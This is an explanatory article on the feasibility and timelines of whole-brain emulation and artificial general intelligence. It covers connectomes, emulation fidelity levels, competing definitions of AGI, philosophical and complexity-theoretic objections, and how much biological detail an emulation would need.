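# Feasibility and timelines of whole-brain emulation and artificial general intelligence

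## What are whole-brain emulation and artificial general intelligence?

Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and connections, and run the model, which would behave as the brain does. Science fiction writers call this "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or even a mouse brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, whatever its design.

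People tend to discuss WBE and AGI together because both would put human abilities into a machine. A WBE has to work the way a brain does, while an AGI only has to match human abilities, by whatever means. A good enough emulation of a human brain would therefore be an AGI, but not every AGI would be an emulation. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers and muscles.

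### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the signalling cells of the brain. A typical neuron collects input on its branches, and when enough input arrives in a short time, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs down a fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron may connect to thousands of others. Brains learn largely through plasticity, meaning changes in the strength and layout of the synapses.

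Real nervous systems are more complicated than this. Most neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, probably pass on smoothly varying signals rather than spikes. Chemicals called neuromodulators, including hormones, also change how whole groups of neurons respond.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers usually cut a dead brain into very thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The images show which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the images show very little of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. A connectome is thus something like a circuit diagram without the component values, which an emulation also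 needs.

The table shows the scale of brain emulation for the animals that researchers study most. The figures come from the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, except for the worm's exact count of 302 neurons, which many authors round to 300.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
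| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

A fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. A perfect emulation of a fly's brain would contain about one neuron for every 600,000 in a human brain.

### Emulation and simulation

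Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote at Oxford University after a workshop of neuroscientists, computing experts and others. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces the functions of old hardware so that a new machine can run the old one's programs. In their usage, a simulation mimics only a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results.

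They also give a formal version. Describe the brain by its state *x* at time *t*. A rule *f* takes the current state and the input *I* and yields the next state, and a rule *g* turns the state into output *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also satisfies F = f. The two rules need to match only up to a relabelling that pairs each state of the model with exactly one state of the brain. Without this relabelling, no software could qualify, because software represents a cell's voltage as a number in memory.

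For example, a printed table of sums and a person who can add will both give 12 for "7 + 5", but the table has no procedure for adding and fails on any sum it doesn't contain. The condition F = f excludes models like this, which produce the right answers by the wrong mechanism.

The definition is too strict for brains. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave quite differently, so nobody could simulate it for long by the formal standard. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a weaker standard. Brains work despite noise, so if the model's errors are smaller than that noise, whatever the model does is something the original might have done. An emulation of a particular woman would respond as she might have responded, but it would not predict what she will say next Tuesday.

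The definition also does not specify how much detail to copy. An emulator of an old games console reproduces its processor and memory but not the physics of its transistors, because the games run the same without it. Nobody yet knows what level of detail a brain emulation would need, and the candidates range from whole brain regions down to single molecules or smaller.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would most likely generate a plausible but false answer. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model is limited in this way because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain,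 so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

Good imitation on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of emulation, and tests on unfamiliar questions are better. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a standard of this kind for a digital worm, which should react as the living worm would when poked or exposed to light, and whose behaviour should not drift from the living worm's over time.

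### Degrees of success

"Emulating a brain" could mean several achievements of very different difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange them in a hierarchy.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
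| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each scanned object has its entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
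| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal-identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are milestones, since no emulation is running at that stage. The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most for what people hope to get from the technology. A generic (level 4) emulation of a human would have human abilities but no particular person's memories, which is enough for AGI but useless to anyone who wants a copy of themselves. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to cover a whole brain. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing for level 5 by checking whether people who knew the animal can recognise it in the emulation.

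Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons (90% in the report, 95% on its website), follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run at the time scale of spikes. Each neuron must be at least a "point neuron", a simplified unit with no branching shape that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold.

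This is a deliberately low bar. A model can meet it and still predict the brain's activity badly. The report treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings from the living animal. The list also omits plasticity, so a minimal emulation might be unable to learn, which would put level 4 out of reach. Schons, who led the project behind the report, sets a higher bar in his own essay, arguing that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and other modulatory systems, and certain non-neuronal cells.

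Whether an emulation would be conscious (6b) and whether it would be the same person as the original (6c) are separate questions from whether anyone can build it. Sandberg and Bostrom list both for completeness but set them aside. They argue that success up to level 6a requires no strong metaphysical assumption, while level 6b requires at least the assumption that different physical materials can give rise to the same mental state. A level 5 emulation would not settle the question of identity either. If its software ran on two computers, both emulations would remember the original's childhood equally well, but they could not both be the one person who had it. What people would owe to such beings is another question. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, include moral status and personal agency among the questions that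 a working WBE would raise.

### Where to set the bar for AGI

People use the term "AGI" for quite different achievements. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview in which Legg, an early user of the term, distinguishes two of them. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire human range, including composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first give the system a broad set of ordinary tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a weak point. The system would fail the test if there were a single ordinary task it could not do.

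Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's other well-known founder, means something close to Legg's full AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 must arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass. The test also measures exceptional ability in one field rather than breadth, so a system might pass it and still be very bad at practical tasks such as organising a wedding.

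Other definitions of AGI are based on the work an AI can do. OpenAI has defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Financial Times* interview with Legg. An AI could meet this definition and still fail at many such tasks. A much stricter definition would require AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

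In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast something narrower, a "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches that point, roughly, when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They chose it because AI that good at AI research could speed up everything after it. The standard is very high, but it applies only to AI research, not to other occupations such as nursing or law.

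A system need not meet these definitions in a fixed order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, but a machine can clearly excel at something few people can do while being less reliable at something many people do daily.

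Astra also set off a public argument about whether AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Legg thought it too early to say so and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. People could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

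People might disagree even about whether to score a single model or a group of them. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come as a society of many AI agents that can do more together than any one model. The AGI Society scores each model separately, so it declines to credit Astra with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that a stronger internal OpenAI model found. That is the right way to judge one system's generality, but a company deciding whether to replace its researchers would look only at the models' total output.

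### Possible, affordable, soon

Someone who calls WBE or AGI "feasible" may mean that no law of nature forbids it, that people could build it at a cost they would accept, or that people will probably have built it by some date. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much of the argument about both technologies comes from people switching between these meanings.

Sandberg and Bostrom rest the case for whole-brain emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an idealised computer can compute anything that a physical process computes. If that is right, a computer can in principle compute what a brain does. They add that this would not show that the computation is practical. A simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly reproduce its behaviour, but it may be impossible to run on any computer people could build.

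Claims about cost also go out of date, unlike claims about principle. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that it would cost $7–21 billion for humans to proofread a mouse connectome by correcting errors in the computer's tracing. Schons read the estimate and found the idea of brain emulation absurd. Microscopes and tracing software have since improved, and he now sees a path to the whole connectome for about $100 million.

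When emulation arrives depends on all of this and on whether anyone does the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are working directly on brain emulation, so it could be possible, even affordable, and still be delayed by a lack of staff. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, writes that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime". Slow progress with the worm is a reasonable objection to that forecast, but it isn't evidence that emulation is impossible. It is also a mistake to conclude that a digital human is a few decades away just because brains are physical and computers can model physical things. That argument includes no estimate of the cost or of how fast the work is progressing.

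## Would enough technological progress make both possible?

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectures that if research continues for long enough, people will gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does, because a neglected capability will eventually come by some indirect route, or general progress will make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

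Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might keep inventing other things instead. A long series of hard steps would only delay people if each step is feasible, but they might never manage to build a system so complicated and so intolerant of error that they couldn't use trial and error or test its parts separately. Neither WBE nor AGI looks like such a system, because neuroscientists can check a model neuron against a living one and emulate worms before mice, and AI companies improve systems that already work.

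The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. If ordinary AI did all the work people might want from emulated workers, the conjecture could hold for that work even if nobody ever emulated a brain. Preserving a particular person's memories and character in software is a separate capability, though, and emulating that person's brain is the obvious way to get it. In either case, the conjecture is useful only to someone who already has reason to think the technology is possible.

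### The arguments from emulation and evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments for human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

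Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He defines a machine as a system of parts that interact according to laws. The heart and the liver fit this definition, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. An emulated brain would count as AI almost by definition, since it would behave roughly as a human does.

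The argument depends mostly on the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports this claim partly with an idea close to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which does not show that the computation is practical. He also cites the steady growth in people's ability to understand and simulate biological machines, which is more ordinary and less conclusive evidence.

His other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. This argument supports AGI but not WBE, because engineers could produce intelligence without copying the brain.

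*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a gap in the evolutionary argument: the existence of humans doesn't obviously show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose it is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. The intelligent inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were easy to evolve.

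How serious the gap is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. Someone then learns she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so she should put the probability of heads at 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for worlds with more people. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she learns where she is, which cancels the effect of learning it and leaves even odds.

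The Self-Indication Assumption favours, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where this is true would contain that many times more people in humanity's position. Many will distrust this argument because it uses so little biology to settle a biological question. The Self-Sampling Assumption alone does not favour the hypothesis in this way, so people who use it have to look for evidence they were not bound to see.

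Evolution evidently did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals, since it did so several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. Evolution might still have needed luck to produce nervous systems, or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's, since each of these happened only once.

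Judging by when humans evolved, intelligence probably required only a few "hard" steps, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that ever produce intelligence would do so this early. With a hundred, only about two in ten billion would. The same model implies at most one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. However, any of the few hard steps could have been almost impossibly hard.

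Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolution still has moderate support. They are much less hopeful about rerunning evolution on a computer, which by their estimate could take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations per second for a year. Even another century of steady hardware progress would not provide that much computing power, unless engineers find ways to enormously reduce the computation needed. The argument from evolution also matters less than it did in 2012, because working AI systems are better evidence about how hard AGI is to build than the evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses.

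### What emulation assumes, and what physics allows

"People will be able to emulate a brain" combines several assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom separate in their roadmap.

| Assumption | What it means | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | An ordinary computer can compute everything in the brain that affects behaviour | No software could emulate a brain, though some other artificial device might |
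| Non-organicism | Knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough, without a theory of how the whole brain thinks | Emulation would have to wait for a much fuller science of the brain |
| Scale separation | At some level above atoms, researchers can predict behaviour without tracking anything finer | Emulation would need atomic or even quantum detail and would probably never be affordable |
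| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them | Even a perfect scan would yield a model that behaves wrongly |
| Simulation tractability | People can build a computer able to run the model | Emulation would remain possible only in principle |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body in detail | The project would grow, but would not become impossible |

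None of these failures would rule out AGI. Scale separation is probably the most uncertain of the six, and only neuroscience can settle it.

Physics sets the outer limit on simulation. Landauer's principle implies that erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer at this limit running on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses, could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or about 80 billion for every neuron in a human brain. An electrically realistic model of a neuron needs about 1.2 million arithmetic operations per second, so 20 watts would be enough even if each operation erased ten thousand bits. Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum, but an emulation could also use far more than 20 watts. The limit on speed is even more remote, since quantum mechanics allows a kilogram of matter up to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per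 second.

The limits become severe if an emulation must copy the brain's exact quantum state. Fully describing 300 two-state particles can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid much of that burden, but no measurement can read out the complete quantum state of a single object, so no scanner could capture memories that depended on the brain's exact quantum state.

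It is easier to argue that enough technological progress would make AGI possible than to argue the same for whole-brain emulation, because a human brain already does human-level cognitive work with 20 watts and about 1.4 kilograms of matter. Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits.

### Objections from the philosophy of mind

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so no machine can equal the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. Nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe her own brain, and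 people contradict themselves often enough to make their consistency doubtful.

Chalmers offers a different reply: even if Penrose is right that the brain exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could in principle build artificial devices that exploit the same processes. AGI would then still be possible, but WBE would not, because an emulation is software. Ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough to support Penrose's view, since a computer can calculate what a quantum system does, however slowly. His view requires new, uncomputable physics that affects how neurons fire, and nobody has found any.

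Recent AI results don't change Gödel's theorem. But if the limit it describes doesn't stop OpenAI's models from doing research mathematics, it is hard to see why it would stop a program from doing accountancy.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that skilled people do not follow explicit rules, so programmers could never write those skills down. He was largely right about the rules, but AI researchers avoided the problem by training neural networks on examples, an approach that Chalmers had already noted Dreyfus's argument did not rule out. Language models now write fluent prose and operate ordinary software although nobody has reduced either skill to rules, so the argument is out of date as an objection to AGI. It was never a strong objection to WBE, which would copy a skill by copying the neurons that produce it.

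In 1980, John Searle objected that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook, but understanding none of his answers. AI results have no bearing on this objection, and Searle could hold it and still expect a machine to do every job that people do. Ned Block similarly argued that a system might behave just like an intelligent one without being intelligent. Chalmers sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which is the right measure if AGI is defined by the cognitive work it can do.

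Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical helps run the brain and that no machine could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but considers the question open.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, accepts that the mind is physical but still doubts WBE. A connectome omits hormones and neuromodulators, which in *C. elegans* act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. He concludes that anyone who thinks the mind depends on how the brain functions must look for those functions below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. If WBE required copying the brain molecule by molecule, he thinks it would be out of reach for a very long time.

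This is a good argument against emulating a brain from its connectome alone. But Sandberg and Bostrom ask for a model with all of the brain's relevant properties, and Schons explicitly includes hormones. It might be enough to model a hormone's concentration in each region and its effect on each type of cell, without tracking each molecule.

Mandelbaum's alternative is the biological theory of consciousness, according to which only the right biological machinery can produce experience, so an emulation would feel nothing. Since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, he argues, an emulation might also want nothing, and a billion emulated workers would sit idle. But an idle emulation of an active person would be a failed emulation. If a feeling gets a man out of his chair, it does so through his neurons, and an accurate model of those neurons would include the effect. This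 objection would fail only if feelings affected neurons in a way that a computer could not calculate, and Mandelbaum has already assumed that a computer can calculate all neural events. His argument gives people a strong reason not to upload themselves in the hope of living forever, but much less reason to think that an emulation would not work.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most technical objection to AGI. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle, but claim to prove that training a machine on data cannot produce it in practice.

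Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has yet invented. The data are pairs (*s*, *b*) drawn from a distribution *D*, where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a human might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

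Here B(s) is the set of things a human might do in situation *s*, B is the set of all behaviours and *n* is the length of the situation's description. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B(s)|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that probability by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The learning method need not succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement because if even this is infeasible, so is a close match to human behaviour.

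They link this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which is true. It is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can solve large instances of such problems in a reasonable time. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples. If it returned a program that beat chance on fresh samples, the labels would be predictable, and if it kept failing, they would not be. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so by this reasoning it cannot exist.

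Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems decoys. According to a Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij still holds this view and thinks that even astronomical resources would not bring AI close to a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in *D*. The argument starts with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work. If Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on every efficiently sampleable distribution,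 the theorem would hold, but it would show only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that are known to be learnable. Each step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same proof would even imply that learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level is intractable.

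Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. It would also have to account for the built-in biases that make real learning methods suit some kinds of data, as convolutional networks suit images. One might instead look for some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict, such as the messages a person encrypts with a secret random key, but failing to predict those messages is no obstacle to AGI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

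Recent AI results do not affect the theorem about arbitrary data, which concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the input, so no finite list of successes could refute it. But a system that can do research-level mathematics looks like a counterexample to the forecast by van Rooij and colleagues that systems built in the next few decades would not capture even one coherent capacity of the human mind. They could answer that it does mathematics in an inhuman way, but AGI only has to do the work, so even a sound proof about human-*like* behaviour would not rule out AGI. Such a proof would not apply to WBE either, because an emulation would come from scans of a brain and not only from records of what people do.

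### If development stops

None of these objections shows that WBE or AGI is impossible. But the completion conjecture assumes that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, and Bostrom considers several ways development might stop.

Extinction would end technological progress permanently. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom warns that such figures may be too gloomy, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. A collapse of civilisation would more probably delay progress. He finds it hard to think of a collapse that humans would survive but could never rebuild from.

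Technology might also stagnate. Stagnation would prevent AGI forever only if it blocked every route to it, including brain emulation, machine learning and any approach people haven't thought of yet. WBE is more vulnerable because it is a single route, and the failure of one assumption in the roadmap could block it.

The remaining possibility is a deliberate halt, which Bostrom doubts could last. For it to last, enough people would have to want it, no country or underground group could continue the work in secret, and the policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement might require such extensive surveillance or control over people's minds that it would change human life as much as the forbidden technologies would have. A ban on brain emulation alone would be easier to maintain, at least at first, but advances in other sciences would enable smaller and smaller groups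 to break it.

These conditions are demanding because the conjecture has no deadline. It would still be true if a ban lasted two centuries, even though nobody alive today would live to see an emulated human.

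## How much of the brain's detail must an emulation copy?

A brain emulation is practical only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that builders can leave out the finest detail and still predict the brain's behaviour. Computers have scale separation by design. The voltage on a wire varies slightly, but the next circuit treats any high voltage as a 1 and any low voltage as a 0, so the small variations disappear at each step. An emulator can therefore track the bits and ignore the exact voltages. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating all of the small-scale flow.

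It is unclear whether small disturbances in the brain tend to grow or average out. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so a tiny disturbance can sometimes change behaviour. But brains work despite noise, which suggests that a lot of molecular detail averages out. An emulation only has to do something the original might have done, so it can omit a fine detail if doing so changes individual decisions but not how the brain tends to behave.

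Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels of detail below which an emulation might not need to copy the brain. It might use a simple model of how a synapse affects signals instead of simulating the synapse's chemistry, or track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could treat small columns of cortex as its basic units and ignore the neurons in them.

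### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap's scale of detail adapts one that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. Its numbers are unrelated to those for degrees of success. From level 4 onward, each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Name | What the model adds or tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and reasoning, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
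| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
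| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures are in the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels 1 to 3 need the least computing power but the most theory, because scientists have to know what a brain region does before they can replace it with a module. Levels 8 to 11 would need much less theory of the brain but enormous amounts of data and computing power. Levels 4 to 7 are a compromise in which scientists would need to understand cells but not how cells produce thought.

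Levels 1 to 3 are probably too coarse to capture an individual. A map of regions that all humans share contains nothing about a particular person. Averaging activity also loses the timing of spikes, which matters because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The participants thought this would take scans with 5 × 5 nanometre pixels and slices 50 nanometres thick. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9, at least until researchers understood the basics well enough to run most of it at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought an individual brain would need at least level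 4, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute.

The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap's acknowledgments list only thirteen workshop participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation probably find emulation more plausible than most neuroscientists do.

The choice between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on how much a single neuron computes. A level 4 model can use point neurons, which have no branches. But a real neuron's branches can combine inputs in more complicated ways, so that part of one cell acts like a small network. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 neuron model, however, has only two variables and no realistic biophysics, yet by his count it reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing, about as many as the classic model that tracks ion channels. His comparison ignored the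 branches, so it suggests that a model might omit the ion channels, but not that it could omit the branches.

### Running a brain and letting it learn

An emulation needs forward dynamics, which describe how neurons respond to their inputs from moment to moment while the wiring stays fixed. It also needs update rules, which describe how activity changes synapses and wiring over minutes, days and years. A brain learns as it runs, whereas engineers usually train an artificial neural network first and then run it with fixed connections.

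Scientists understand the forward dynamics much better. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in 1952, and modellers still use them. A model with good forward dynamics and fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, because a brain's wiring changes little in that time. It could recognise a face or finish a sentence. It might even keep a phone number in mind, if neurons do this by keeping one another active. But the model would lose the number when that activity faded. Its behaviour would also increasingly differ from a living brain's, because the living brain would have learned from what had happened.

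Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would be like a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. It would probably be worse off than real patients, because with fixed synapses it couldn't learn even motor skills. Henry Molaison, who developed this amnesia after brain surgery in 1953, still got better at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

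Update rules are hard to measure because a researcher needs to know the state of a synapse before and after some activity. The methods that show a whole brain's synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so each brain provides a single snapshot. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one helps only a little, since their synapses were different to begin with. Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living animal for months, but show little of the molecules inside them. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but rules found by stimulating them artificially may not hold for natural activity.

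The rules of synaptic plasticity could still be fairly simple. About 200 kinds of molecule take part, but many may be redundant ways of performing a few functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables per synapse would very likely cover most of what researchers have observed. But long-term changes also depend on neurons switching genes on and off, and nobody knows whether a model could leave that out.

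Drugs, sleep loss and genes show how much molecular conditions can matter. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a conversation and not remember it the next day. People who lose a night's sleep retain less of what they have just learned. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotion. Some studies also link differences in thinking to a change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, although the effect is small and disputed. Yet many people can still think and talk after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury. This contrast suggests that the forward dynamics tolerate errors better than the update rules do. The comparison is loose, because losing some tissue is different from running all of it slightly wrongly, and a large enough dose of a benzodiazepine also leaves people unable to talk.

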